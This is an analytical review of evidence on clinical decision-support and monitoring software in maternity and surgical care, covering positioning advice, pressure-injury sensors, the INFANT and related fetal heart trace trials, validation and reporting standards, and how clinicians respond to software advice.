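A system that gave advice based on BUMPES would need data on whether the woman has an epidural, whether this is her first baby and whether her cervix is fully open. Staff already record all of this. A motion sensor could add the angle of her body and how long she has stayed in one position. The system could then suggest that she lie on her side, and leave the choice to her. It should not suggest this to women who have given birth before or have no epidural, because the trial didn't include them.

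A hospital could print the advice to lie down on a card. Software would be worth using if it could predict which women benefit most from lying down, but so far there is little evidence for making that prediction. The BUMPES researchers found no sign that the benefit depended on the mother's age, the length of the pregnancy, earlier use of oxytocin or how deprived her neighbourhood was.

None of the labour-ward software in the earlier sections specialises in the mother's position. A monitor like HARMONI, which is meant to suggest next steps, might eventually suggest a change of position, and other groups may have built something similar.

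### The sideways tilt during a caesarean

During a caesarean the woman lies on her back, so the team traditionally tilts the table about 15° to her left to move the womb off the vena cava. *Effect of Maternal Table Tilt During Cesarean Delivery Under Spinal Anesthesia* traces this custom to a time when anaesthetists mostly waited for blood pressure to drop before giving a drug to raise it. Over the past decade, many have begun giving the drug continuously from the start. If it keeps her blood pressure up, the tilt may add little benefit, and it can make the surgeon's work more awkward.

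In *Hemodynamic effects of lateral tilt before and after spinal anesthesia*, Hasanin, Soryal and colleagues (2018) measured blood pressure and the heart's output in 105 women to find out whether the tilt still helps once the spinal has taken effect. Both studies are observational, so to justify a fixed angle, researchers would need to randomly assign the tilt among women who receive the modern drug treatment.

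A system that recommended an angle would need data on the tilt of the table, the mother's blood pressure, how much of the drug she is receiving and, ideally, her heart's output. Suppose her blood pressure is the same whether she is flat or tilted, but the anaesthetist has to give twice as much of the drug when she is flat. Software that measured only blood pressure would miss the effect of the tilt, because the extra drug hides it. The table-tilt study sensibly looks at how much of the drug women need.

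Past records would be a poor guide here as well. If nearly every woman was tilted about 15°, software could learn very little about tilts of 0° or 30°. And if the records came from before continuous drug treatment, it would learn how well the tilt works without that treatment, which many hospitals now use.

### The operating table in robotic surgery

A steeper tilt gives the surgeon a better view but puts more strain on the patient, so software should recommend the smallest angle that lets the surgeon operate safely. Silva and colleagues report that surgeons use an average of 28° in robotic gynaecological surgery, while an average of 16.4° was enough for benign conditions. The difference between these averages overstates the unnecessary tilt, because the 28° includes cancer operations, which can need a steeper angle when the surgeon removes lymph nodes. Even so, surgeons probably tilt some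 patients further than necessary, and software that imitated them would do the same.

Few hospitals seem to have a rule that software could apply. In Souki and colleagues' survey, a third of the anaesthetists set no limit on the angle and 69% set no limit on the time. Only six of 289 worked somewhere with a policy. Experts also disagree about shoulder braces, which stop the patient from sliding but may injure the nerves to the arm. The American Society of Anesthesiologists advises against them, while Silva and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no increase in these injuries. About 31% of the survey's respondents used them.

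The system would need to sense the tilt angle, how long the patient has been at that angle, how far the patient has slid and the pressure under the body. Eye pressure would also be useful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Angular threshold for intraocular pressure elevation during robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, measured it at 11 points during prostate operations at tilts of 18° to 28° to find the angle at which it rises. (One of them works for Mindray, a medical equipment maker.) Such a threshold could trigger a warning, but it would mark a rise in eye pressure, not a loss of vision, which is too rare for a study of ordinary size to measure.

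Much of what the system would need to check is hidden. *The second "time-out"* notes that the robot's arms and the surgical drapes cover the patient, while the surgeon sits away from the table. It proposes that staff pause during long operations, turn on the lights and look under the drapes at the patient's limbs and padding. The arms and drapes would also block a ceiling camera's view, so sensors under the patient seem more promising.

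Sometimes the best advice is to change the operation, which a system that only chooses between angles could not suggest. *New steps of robot-assisted radical prostatectomy using the extraperitoneal approach* describes how a Japanese team removed the prostate by a route outside the lining of the abdomen, with the patient flat or tilted by only 5°. The team chose this route in advance for patients with glaucoma, severe heart valve disease or an aneurysm in the brain.

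New equipment doesn't necessarily change surgeons' habits. Wayne, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in Positioning for Robotic Prostatectomy*, note that newer robots let the patient lie with his legs flat, which may avoid the injuries that stirrups cause. Most surgeons still use stirrups, so software that imitated these surgeons would recommend them too.

### Systems that measure, remind, recommend or move

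Existing systems do four different jobs, and they leave different decisions to the staff.

| Job | Example | What staff still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | A mat that maps the pressure under the patient | Decide whether to move her, and how |
| Remind | A chest sensor linked to a screen that shows when a turn is due | Set the interval and turn her |
| Recommend | A camera that proposes the height of a scanner table | Check the proposal |
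| Move | An operating table linked to a surgical robot | Choose the new angle |

The simplest systems only detect how the patient lies. *Detecting Patient Position Using Bed-Reaction Forces for Pressure Injury Prevention and Management* describes one that uses the forces under the bed. Pressure mats show staff a coloured map of where the patient's weight rests. Hoque, Aylward‐Wotton and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of Continuous Pressure Monitoring Systems for Pressure Ulcer Prevention*, reviewed 24 studies of such systems, including two randomised trials. In both trials, staff could see the map for only one of two groups of patients, and the number of new pressure injuries did not differ significantly between the groups. One trial lasted only three days, and the other lasted up to 14 but lost some of its data. In the three-day trial, patients who already had a pressure injury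 developed fewer new ones if staff could see the map (10.5% against 26.1%), but this subgroup result needs confirming.

The pressure map can change what staff do without clearly helping the patient. In one surgical study in the review, the median pressure at the base of the spine was 37.9 mmHg when staff could see the readings and 44 mmHg when they couldn't. No patient in either phase developed a pressure injury, so it's unclear whether the lower pressure benefited patients.

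It is also unclear which reading should count as dangerous. Hoque and colleagues trace the common threshold of 32 mmHg to studies of tiny blood vessels at the fingernail, which provide little information about the deep tissue over the spine or heel. In the three-day trial, more than 99% of patients had readings above 40 mmHg, so an alarm set at that level would go off for almost everyone.

Intensive care staff are supposed to turn patients by at least 20° every two hours, but they often don't. The Leaf sensor sticks to a patient's chest and uses the direction of gravity to detect their position. A screen at the nurses' station then shows which patients are due for a turn.

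In *Effect of a wearable patient sensor on care delivery*, Pickham, Berte and colleagues (2018) tested a wearable sensor on 1,312 patients in two intensive care units at a Californian hospital. Nurses used its data for half the patients and ordinary reminders for the rest. Five of the 659 patients in the sensor group developed a pressure injury (0.7%), compared with 15 of 653 in the other group (2.3%). That is about one injury prevented for every 65 patients.

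This is the best evidence that any of these systems helps patients, but it rests on only 20 injuries. With one more in the sensor group, the result would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trial also had fewer patients than the 1,812 planned in *Evaluating optimal patient-turning procedures for reducing hospital-acquired pressure ulcers (LS-HAPU)* (Pickham, Ballew and colleagues, 2016), and staff knew which patients had the sensor in use. Patients in the sensor group spent 67% of the time in line with the turning schedule, against 54% in the other group, and their turns were no larger. Such a modest change seems unlikely to have prevented two thirds of injuries, so the true effect may well be smaller. Swift, in *Body sensor providing feedback to bedside staff*, asks for longer studies to show whether improvements in care last. They may not. In a study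 that Hoque and colleagues review, nine wheelchair users shifted their weight much more often while a system gave them feedback, and much less once it stopped.

The value of a repositioning reminder depends on its schedule. *Patient Repositioning during Hospitalization and Prevention of Pressure Ulcers* traces the rule of turning patients every two hours to a 1999 observational study of only 100 patients. *Effect of Varying Repositioning Frequency on Pressure Injury Prevention* (2022) reports TEAM-UP, a trial that used wearable sensors to prompt staff in nine nursing homes. The researchers randomly assigned each home to turn its residents every two, three or four hours. None of the 992 residents in the analysis developed a pressure injury in four weeks. Staff kept to the schedule 95% of the time with four-hour intervals, but only 80% with two-hour intervals.

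The researchers conclude that many residents don't need turning every two hours. They compare the absence of injuries in the trial with an earlier rate of 5.24%, but that rate covers 12 months. At the same rate, 992 people would have only about four injuries in four weeks. The trial also left out residents at severe risk and used good foam mattresses, so its results don't apply to intensive care. The results do suggest that in some nursing homes, sensors that enforced the two-hour rule would prompt staff to wake people for no benefit.

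A better system might recommend a turning interval for each patient. *Effectiveness of skin interface pressure and temperature monitoring for pressure injury prevention* reports that paraplegic patients had fewer pressure injuries when staff planned turns around pressure and skin temperature. Some patients went up to three and a half hours between turns.

Camera systems that recommend a position already exist for CT scanners. *Automated patient positioning in CT using a 3D camera* describes one made by Siemens Healthineers, which its researchers tested on images of children. A camera on the ceiling measures the distance to each point on the child's body, and software fits a model of a human body to these measurements. The software then proposes the table height that puts the correct part of the body at the centre of the scanner. The system in *A comparison between manual and artificial intelligence–based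 automatic positioning in CT imaging* uses neural networks to find landmarks such as the knees and the top of the breastbone, which determine where the first scan should start and end.

Systems that propose a table height for a scan have an easier task than one that advises a woman in labour, because the best height follows from geometry and researchers can check each proposal against the scan. A midwife cannot measure afterwards whether a particular woman would have done better on her side. *Design of a Diagnostic System for Patient Recovery*, a demonstration that uses images to check how far a patient has turned in bed, still needed experts to define the correct postures. Similar camera checks for the operating table are hard to find.

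The da Vinci Xi robot can link to an operating table by Bluetooth, so that the table and the robot's arms move together. *Robotic hernia repair II. English version* describes this arrangement in an account of 118 operations. Without the link, staff may have to detach the robot from the patient and reattach it to change the tilt. According to *Implementation of robotic rectal surgery training programme*, the link lets surgeons attach the robot once for a whole rectal operation. The staff choose the angle, and the table gives no advice. Accounts of surgical technique can show that the link works, but only a comparison with ordinary tables could show whether it prevents injuries.

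Linking the operating table to the robot could make some advice easier to follow. Silva and colleagues suggest resting the patient's legs for ten minutes after every two hours of surgery, although they acknowledge that there is no good evidence for it. The team could level the patient for the break without detaching the robot, and software could remind them when it is due. A trial should test whether the breaks help before anyone builds that reminder.

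## What clinical validation has to show

A warning about a baby's heart trace helps only if six things go right in turn. The monitor has to record the correct signal, and the software has to interpret it correctly. Someone on the ward has to notice the warning, decide to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, and do it in time. That action then has to leave the mother or baby better off.

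Each step depends on the one before. Suppose 100 babies are running short of oxygen, and staff would deliver all of them too late without the software. The monitor gets a usable signal from 95% of the babies, and the software raises an alarm for 80% of those. Staff notice 90% of the alarms, half of the alarms they notice change their decision, and they deliver the baby in time in 80% of those cases. The software then saves 27 babies (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.27). If it raised an alarm for 90% of the babies with a usable signal instead of 80%, it would save about three more. If three quarters of the noticed alarms changed a decision instead of half, it would save about 14 more.

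### Which study tests which step

| Step | How it can fail | Study that tests it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct input | The monitor picks up the mother's pulse | Silent trial |
| Correct output | The software mistakes a rise in heart rate for a fall | Retrospective test, then silent trial |
| Noticed by staff | A midwife has stopped looking at alerts because most are false | Usability study, then observation on the ward |
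| Changed decision | The obstetrician sees the alert and waits, as she would have anyway | Randomised trial that records decisions |
| Timely action | The operating room is occupied | Randomised trial that records times |
| Better outcome | The injury happened before labour | Large randomised trial, then monitoring after release |

In a retrospective test, researchers run the software on stored recordings and compare its output with experts' readings or with what happened to the baby. This is quick and cheap, and most of the newer programs for heart traces have passed only this kind of test. But researchers often leave out the worst recordings, and because the births are already over, the test can't show how staff would respond to an alarm or whether their response would help.

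In a silent trial, the software runs on patients' data in real time while the researchers hide its output from the staff treating them. It has to cope with sensors that slip and measurements that staff enter late. The researchers can also count how many alarms a midwife would get in a shift.

A usability study shows whether clinicians can find and understand the output, usually in made-up cases. The Boston experiment also recorded which suggestions staff accepted, but it too was a simulation.

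A randomised trial can show whether advice changes anything by comparing what staff do with and without it. But the trial may be too small or too short to detect rare harms, and hospitals change after it ends, so somebody has to keep monitoring the software. For example, a program that still used NICE's rules on late decelerations from before the November 2025 amendment would now grade some traces wrongly.

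### What researchers should report

Reporting standards list what researchers should disclose about a study. They don't specify how well the software must perform, so a trial can follow a standard perfectly and still show that the software is useless.

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI system on real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published it in 2022 as *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems driven by artificial intelligence*. Researchers who follow it report who used the system, how much training those users had and how easy they found the system to use. They also report how often users agreed with the advice, why they departed from it, what went wrong, and whether anyone altered the software during the study.

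CONSORT-AI (2020) adds items about software to CONSORT, the general standard for reporting randomised trials. Researchers have to state the software version, describe how they obtained its input and handled poor or missing data, explain how its output contributed to decisions, and analyse its errors. Much of this concerns the early steps in the table. If a trial finds no benefit, readers need these details to work out why.

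Surgical robots are harder to evaluate because surgeons improve with practice and manufacturers keep changing the machines. The IDEAL framework divides the evaluation of a new operation into five stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term monitoring. *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* (Marcus, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) applies it to robots and recommends that comparative studies use standard outcomes and allow for the learning curve. Comparing a surgeon's tenth robotic operation with her five-hundredth conventional one would make the robot look worse than it is. The paper also recommends that hospitals and developers pool data openly after a robot is released.

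### The INFANT trial

INFANT, the program that colours abnormal heart traces by severity, has had the largest test of any software that reads them. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* (Brocklehurst, 2016) explains why researchers expected it to work. In one study of 38 babies born severely short of oxygen, staff took an average of 91 minutes to recognise moderate abnormalities and 128 minutes to recognise severe ones. If staff overlook bad traces, software that points them out should prevent some injuries.

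The software had also done well in three retrospective tests by the Plymouth group that developed it, matching expert obstetricians and doing better than routine care. In one test on labours that had ended in stillbirth, it recommended intervention more than six hours before staff had intervened and more than two hours before the experts would have.

But the version in the trial may have been able to do less. Brocklehurst describes the Plymouth system as one that considers the individual woman's labour and offers advice on managing it. The trial version gave no advice. *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017) reports that the trial version's alerts also ignored how long the labour had lasted, how fast it was progressing and whether the baby had passed meconium (its first stool) into the waters. But O'Sullivan and colleagues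 list some clinical information among the software's inputs, so the accounts conflict.

INFANT ran on Guardian, a system that displays the heart trace and the woman's records without interpreting them. INFANT first checked the signal quality. If the signal was good enough, INFANT displayed the baseline, variability, accelerations, decelerations and contractions, then assessed the overall pattern. It gave a blue alert for a mild abnormality, yellow for a moderate one and red for a severe one.

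All 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland that used Guardian took part. Between January 2010 and August 2013, they recruited 47,062 women whom staff had judged to need continuous monitoring. A computer randomly assigned each woman to have the alerts switched on or off. Staff used Guardian for both groups, so the alerts were the only planned difference. The researchers taught staff to use the software but gave them no extra training in how to respond to an abnormal trace. They later excluded about 1,000 women, mostly because of missing or incomplete consent forms.

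The main outcome combined deaths, serious brain disturbance, and neonatal unit stays of at least 48 hours by babies who showed signs of compromise at birth.

| | Alerts on | Alerts off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Babies | 23,263 | 23,351 |
| Any poor outcome | 172 | 171 |
| Stillbirth in labour or death within 28 days | 7 | 6 |
| Brain disturbance treated by cooling | 18 | 21 |
| Admission with signs of compromise | 147 | 144 |
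| Caesarean | 24.4% | 23.8% |
| Forceps or suction | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| Fetal blood sampling | 10.3% | 9.5% |

The adjusted risk ratio for a poor outcome was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the result is consistent with anything from an 18% reduction in poor outcomes to a 25% increase. The researchers can rule out the halving they had planned to detect. Among the children followed up at age two, average developmental scores were almost the same in both groups (98.0 and 97.2).

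The evidence on the worst injuries is weaker. Admissions made up 85% of the poor outcomes, and most of those babies presumably recovered. For brain disturbance that needed cooling, the confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 1.61, so even with 46,000 women, the trial can't rule out that the alerts halved these injuries or made them 60% more common.

### Where the chain broke

The alerts led staff to test the acidity of blood from the baby's scalp slightly more often. After the trial, the researchers ran the software over the recordings from both groups and found 13% fewer yellow alerts per hour in the group whose staff could see them. Brocklehurst and colleagues suggest that staff may have responded to the alerts by reducing the oxytocin, which would have prevented further yellow alerts, but they have no direct evidence of this.

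These changes did not lead to faster births. The median time from the last red alert to the birth was 58 minutes in both groups, and caesareans for an immediate threat to life were about equally common.

One reason may be that staff had too many alerts to take each one seriously. Nearly every woman (97.5%) had at least one alert, and the median was nine per labour. Only about 11% of women had a red alert. But even if every woman whose baby had a poor outcome was in that group, they would have made up fewer than one in ten of it.

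Many red alerts were also wrong. An expert obstetrician reviewed 473 readable traces and judged that the last red alert reflected a valid concern about the baby in only 58%. In 27%, the monitor had picked up the mother's heart rate, an input error. In 8%, the software had misclassified accelerations, and the rest had other causes.

The most useful evidence comes from a review in which an obstetrician, a neonatologist and a midwife assessed the care of 71 babies who had an adverse outcome and acidic blood. They judged that better care might have changed the outcome in 27 cases (38%), 14 of the 35 with the alerts on and 13 of the 36 with them off. In most of these 27 cases, staff seem to have recognised the abnormal trace but made the wrong decision about it, and an alert gives such clinicians no new information.

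Care seems to have failed mainly between noticing an abnormality and deciding what to do about it. The panel probably knew how each case had ended, which tends to make mistakes look more obvious, and 71 is a small number. Still, the finding is consistent with the unchanged time to birth.

The review also implies a limit on how much the software could have achieved. If 38% of all poor outcomes were avoidable, preventing half of the avoidable ones would have reduced the total by 19%, which is just outside the trial's confidence interval. The true effect was therefore probably smaller, although the avoidable share may differ for less severe cases.

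If the software added a recommended action to each alert, the recommendation would be only as reliable as the alert. In the group with alerts on, 2,335 women had a red alert. If 42% of those alerts were invalid, as in the expert's sample, a program that advised immediate delivery at every red alert would have given about 980 women advice based on the mother's pulse or some other error. The software needs to detect when the signal doesn't come from the baby before it recommends anything.

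### Did staff learn from the alerts?

The same midwives and doctors treated both groups. Devoe argues that repeated exposure to the alerts may have taught staff to read traces better on their own, so women without alerts benefited too. He also suggests that staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a trial. Robert Keith, who helped to develop the software, criticised the trial's design in a letter, *The INFANT study-a flawed design foreseen*. *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, a commentary by Frasch, Boylan and colleagues (2017), cites the letter.

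Staff can learn from feedback. Brocklehurst describes a hospital where 74% of babies in poor condition at birth had received substandard care. After regular audits with feedback to staff, this fell to 23%. It rose to 32% over the following year, then dropped to 9% when the hospital made training in heart traces compulsory. Some outcomes in INFANT were also better than the researchers had predicted. There were 0.3 deaths per 1,000 births instead of about 1.05, and 0.8 cases of brain disturbance that needed cooling per 1,000 instead of 1.3. Learning in both groups could explain this, but so could inaccurate predictions.

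However, most clinicians would have had few chances to learn. Each unit recruited an average of about 45 women a month, and about half of them had alerts. In a unit with 100 midwives, each would have cared for a woman with alerts about once every four or five months. Doctors would have seen these women more often.

If staff had learned a great deal, the share of bad outcomes that better care might have prevented should also have fallen below what earlier studies found. Brocklehurst and colleagues report that it was similar. (With 13 of 36 cases in the group without alerts, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%, so a modest fall could have gone unnoticed.)

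Brocklehurst and colleagues also reply that they had expected some clinicians to be naturally poor at recognising patterns, and that these clinicians would need the alerts however much training they had. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Learning from the alerts would hide their benefit completely only if staff came to read traces as well without them as with them. Partial learning would hide only part of it. If the alerts reduce poor outcomes by 30% and staff keep half of that improvement when the alerts are off, poor outcomes without alerts would be 15% less common than before the trial. The risk ratio would then be 0.70 / 0.85 = 0.82, at the edge of the confidence interval. So learning could well have hidden a small benefit. It would have hidden a large one only if most of the improvement had carried over, which seems unlikely because most midwives rarely saw the alerts.

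The researchers could look for learning by comparing the groups in each unit's first months with its last. They could also have prevented most of the problem by randomly assigning whole hospitals, but women in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional woman then provides less information. The number of women has to increase by a factor of:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

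Here m is the number of women per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between hospitals. INFANT had about 1,960 women per hospital. Even if ρ were 0.001, the factor would be almost 3, and the researchers would have needed about 139,000 women.

### The other trials of computerised traces

Two other randomised trials compared computer analysis of the trace with reading by eye. *Central fetal monitoring with and without computer analysis*, by Nunes, Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues, tested Omniview-SisPorto on 7,730 women in five British hospitals from 2011 to 2014. The software analysed the traces at a central station and issued alerts in real time. Sixteen babies (0.40%) in the software group had very acidic blood (metabolic acidosis), compared with 22 (0.58%) in the other group. The risk ratio was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 1.31.

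The rate was 0.58% without the software and 0.40% with it, which could be a reduction of almost a third or no reduction at all. The researchers had planned for a rate of 2.8% without the software, about five times the rate they observed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.58% to 0.40%, they would have needed about 47,000 women, as many as INFANT recruited.

Devoe writes that no large randomised trial has tested Omniview-SisPorto, but he seems to have overlooked this trial. He cites an observational study from a Portuguese hospital, where brain injuries from lack of oxygen and caesareans both fell during the 14 years it used the system. Obstetric care changed in many other ways in that time, so the software may explain only part of the decline, or none of it.

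The third trial, at a single hospital in Sofia, is the only one with a clearly favourable result. It tested the program that scores the heart trace out of 18. Campanile, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2018), in *Intrapartum cardiotocography with and without computer analysis*, report that 5 of 360 babies in the software group had metabolic acidosis, compared with 16 of 360 in the other group. With two more cases in the software group, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual threshold. Brocklehurst and colleagues give the trial's size as 220 women, apparently a misprint for 720.

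This program might do better than INFANT for two reasons. It measures tiny fluctuations in the heart rate that people can't easily judge by eye, so it adds something to a clinician's reading. The hospital also had more room for improvement, since 4.4% of babies had metabolic acidosis without the software, about eight times the rate in the five British hospitals. But larger trials often fail to repeat the results of small trials at one hospital. This trial may also have compared more than software with reading by eye. According to ISRCTN's *Indirect quantitative cardiotocography (qCTG) versus indirect standard cardiography plus fetal blood sampling*, the other group's care included blood sampling.

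Campanile and colleagues combined the three trials, with 54,492 women, and found a risk ratio for metabolic acidosis of 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.40). Their method gives small trials a lot of weight when trials disagree, and INFANT alone found slightly more acidosis with the alerts on, contrary to their statement that INFANT drives this result because of its size. The three trials together had 169 cases in each group. Campanile and colleagues also counted the roughly two in five INFANT babies without a complete blood result as healthy, which makes acidosis look rarer than it was but probably affects both groups equally.

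The average is of limited use because the three programs measured different things, and about 74% of the variation between the trials' results was beyond what chance would explain. Alerts based on the features clinicians already look for did not improve outcomes in two British trials. A score based on other features did well in one trial and needs to be tested in a larger one.

A randomised trial may also test the Fetal Reserve Index, which adds the mother's risk factors to the trace. *FRI a Method of Reading Cardiotocography (CTG) in Labor* (2024) describes the planned trial, in women with a worrying trace. Staff would use the index for one group and the usual protocol for the other.

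### A paper form in India

If the weak point is the decision staff make after an abnormality appears, a hospital could try to improve it without software. In 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) published the Labour Care Guide, a paper form on which staff record the condition of the mother and baby and the progress of labour. Staff circle any value that crosses its printed threshold, then write down their assessment and a plan they have discussed with the woman. INFANT's software also alerted staff to abnormal values, but it did not require a plan.

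Vogel, Pujar and colleagues tested the form in four Indian hospitals (*Effects of the WHO Labour Care Guide on cesarean section in India*, 2024). Every hospital had more than 4,000 births a year and a caesarean rate of at least 30%. All four began with usual care, then switched to the form one at a time, at two-month intervals and in random order. Each hospital's staff therefore used only one method at a time, which largely avoids the objection to INFANT. The new approach also included training and regular reviews of care.

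The researchers looked mainly at first-time mothers at term whose baby was head-down and whose labour had started by itself. Their caesarean rate was 45.2% under usual care and 39.7% with the form. The risk ratio was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.33, so the form could have prevented nearly half of the caesareans or increased them by a third. More than 26,000 women gave birth during the trial, but four hospitals are too few to separate the form's effect from other differences between hospitals and changes over time.

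Vogel and colleagues' trial was a pilot meant to guide larger trials, and it doesn't show that a paper form works better than software. Its main aim was to reduce caesareans at hospitals that performed a great many, while INFANT's was to prevent injuries to babies. But a form that asks for a plan addresses the step where INFANT seems to have failed, and a larger trial could test whether that helps.

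### A tool that clinicians find easy to use

Fit4Labour, a research tool from the University of Oxford, is at a much earlier stage. It combines computer analysis of the heart trace with risk factors such as the mother's age, diabetes and meconium. Around the start of labour, it estimates the risk that the baby will die or suffer seizures or a brain disturbance, and shows it as a number with a green, amber or red label. Its developers used more than 147,000 recordings linked to birth outcomes.

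*Multicenter Usability Evaluation and Co-Development of a Digital Decision-Support Tool*, published by Tome, Laurent and colleagues in July 2026, describes a study of the tool with 15 midwives and 11 doctors at three English hospitals. Twelve of them, at Oxford, helped to improve successive versions, and the rest tried the final version in Birmingham and Buckinghamshire. They watched a five-minute video that didn't explain how to operate the tool, then used it on four invented cases and filled in a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

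The final version scored 85.8 on average, and the researchers count anything above 80 as excellent. The average was 94.2 among three midwives in Buckinghamshire but 76.3 among four in Birmingham, who found the tool harder to learn. Participants liked it and compared it to a co-pilot, but some thought its list of risk factors was incomplete.

This is reasonable evidence that clinicians can operate the tool and understand its output, but weaker evidence that they would notice a change from green to amber during a busy shift, because the researchers used dedicated rooms to minimize interruptions. There were no patients, so the study couldn't show whether the risk scores were correct or whether acting on them would help. Tome and colleagues say that only a study in real practice can show whether acting on them would help. INFANT's alerts were also simple to understand, but they weren't effective.

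### A trial of 400 women in Jerusalem

A trial called ORACLE-AI is testing a caesarean predictor on women in labour. Hadassah Medical Organization's *Obstetric Risk Assessment & Cesarean-delivery in Labor Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a dashboard that shows staff the probability of an unplanned caesarean, with a confidence interval and a graph of how the probability has changed. The software uses information from admission, internal examinations, contractions and staff's notes on the heart trace, and updates the probability every five to seven minutes. It does not issue alerts or recommend any action.

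The researchers plan to include 400 women having their first baby at one hospital in Jerusalem. Staff will be able to see the dashboard for half of them. The trial began on 19 May 2026, and Hadassah Medical Organization was still recruiting in late June, so there are no results yet. The trial's online listing (Syfrah, 2026) gives 30 December 2026 as the planned completion date for the main outcome and April 2027 for the whole study.

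The main outcome is the rate of unplanned caesareans, and the researchers expect the dashboard to be "non-inferior" to usual care. This means the rate is not higher by more than an agreed margin:

upper limit of the confidence interval for (rate with dashboard − rate without) < margin

It makes sense to check whether the dashboard increases caesareans, because a displayed 70% chance of a caesarean might persuade an obstetrician to stop waiting, and so help to bring about the operation it predicted. But the registry entry gives no margin for the largest acceptable rise, and a trial of this size can't support a strict one. If 20% of women in both groups had an unplanned caesarean, with 200 women per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 8 percentage points fewer to 8 points more. That would rule out a rise from 20% to 29%, but not one from 20% to 27%. To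 have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 5 points, the trial would need about 2,000 women in total.

The trial will provide almost no evidence about harm to babies. At INFANT's rate of 0.7%, 400 births would include about three poor outcomes. If the dashboard made no difference, all three would still fall in the same group one time in four. The dashboard group would also have about a one in four chance of having no poor outcomes in its 200 births, and even then the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, about twice INFANT's rate.

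So if the dashboard group has fewer caesareans, nobody will know whether the babies paid for it. The researchers could only find out with a far larger trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of women per group is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the software.

| Outcome | Without software | With software | Women needed in total |
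| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unplanned caesarean | 20% | 15% | 1,800 |
| Poor outcome as defined in INFANT | 0.7% | 0.35% | 13,400 |
| Poor outcome as defined in INFANT | 0.7% | 0.525% | 62,300 |
| Brain disturbance treated by cooling | 0.084% | 0.042% | 112,000 |

ORACLE-AI could still show how the software's output affects the staff's decisions, which Hadassah (2026) describes as the trial's aim. Its 400 women may be enough to detect a large effect on those decisions. The researchers will record the time from the first sign of trouble to the surgeon's first cut, the kind of measurement that helped to explain INFANT's result. As in INFANT, the same staff will presumably treat both groups.

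A larger American study is testing a simpler calculator that estimates the risk of a caesarean when staff induce labour. Decentrialz lists 14 labour wards that will introduce the calculator in random order. Veeva gives an expected total of 20,000 women but classes the study as non-randomised. At INFANT's rate, about 140 of their babies would have a poor outcome. The researchers plan to compare caesareans and complications in the mothers, but unless they also record the babies' outcomes, they won't learn whether any fall in caesareans was safe for the babies.

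## When clinicians should follow the advice, and when they do

Clinicians rely on a machine appropriately when they follow its good advice and refuse its bad advice. Reducing how often they accept bad advice often makes them reject more good advice, and vice versa. For example, a resource nurse who refuses every suggestion is never misled by the software but gets no benefit from it.

Whether she should accept a suggestion depends on how likely it is to be good and on what each kind of error would cost. Let p be the chance that the suggestion is better than what she would otherwise do, B the benefit if it is better, and C the harm if it is worse. On average, accepting it does more good than harm if:

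p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

If the harm from a bad room assignment is twice the benefit of a good one, a clinician should accept suggestions that are more than 67% likely to be good. If the harm from bad advice about surgery is nine times the benefit of good advice, the threshold rises to 90%.

The software's overall accuracy is only a rough guide to whether its advice is right for a particular patient. The Boston software had no information about which room had cardiac monitoring, so it could be right about 98% of women and still be wrong about most of those with heart problems. A nurse who knows only the 98% figure will follow the software even for women with heart problems, when she shouldn't.

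### The experiment on the simulated ward

Gombolay and colleagues studied how 24 doctors and nurses responded to the Boston software's advice. Each participant played the resource nurse in four ten-minute games on the simulated ward. A robot gave the advice in two games and a computer gave it in the other two. The robot and the computer each gave good advice in one game and bad advice in the other. Some participants played both good-advice games first, and the rest played both bad-advice games first. Nobody told them whether the advice was good or bad.

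The robot and the computer used the same synthetic voice, and the same words appeared on the screen, so they differed only in the robot's body and gestures. Good advice was the software's top-ranked assignment, and bad advice was one from the bottom of the ranking, such as putting a new patient in an occupied room or sending a woman who had just had surgery to triage.

| | Robot | Computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
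| Good advice accepted | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 176 of 203 (86.7%) |
| Bad advice accepted | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |
| Correct responses overall | 366 of 412 (88.8%) | 369 of 417 (88.5%) |

Participants accepted slightly more of the robot's advice, both good and bad, but chance could easily explain either difference (p = 0.24 for good advice and 0.34 for bad).

Gombolay and colleagues define a Type I error as accepting bad advice and a Type II error as rejecting good advice, but their results table swaps the labels. The table lists the rates at which people rejected good advice, 9.6% from the robot and 13.3% from the computer, as Type I errors. Readers who apply the paper's definitions will therefore mistake them for the rates at which people accepted bad advice.

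The swapped labels also affect the researchers' claim that the Type I error rate was statistically equivalent for the robot and the computer. If they use "Type I" as it is used in the table, they showed equivalence only for rejecting good advice. Accepting bad advice is usually more dangerous for patients, and for that error the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 percentage points fewer errors with the robot to 9 points more.

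Participants refused nearly nine in ten bad suggestions, which is encouraging, but many of those must have been easy to recognise. The board shows whether a room is occupied, but not whether it has the right monitor. Some refusals marked wrong may also have been right, because a suggestion counted as good if the software ranked it highest. A nurse who refused a poor room for a woman with a heart condition would have been marked wrong if the software had ranked that room highest. Participants also didn't choose an assignment before hearing the advice, so some who accepted it may have been about to make the same choice anyway.

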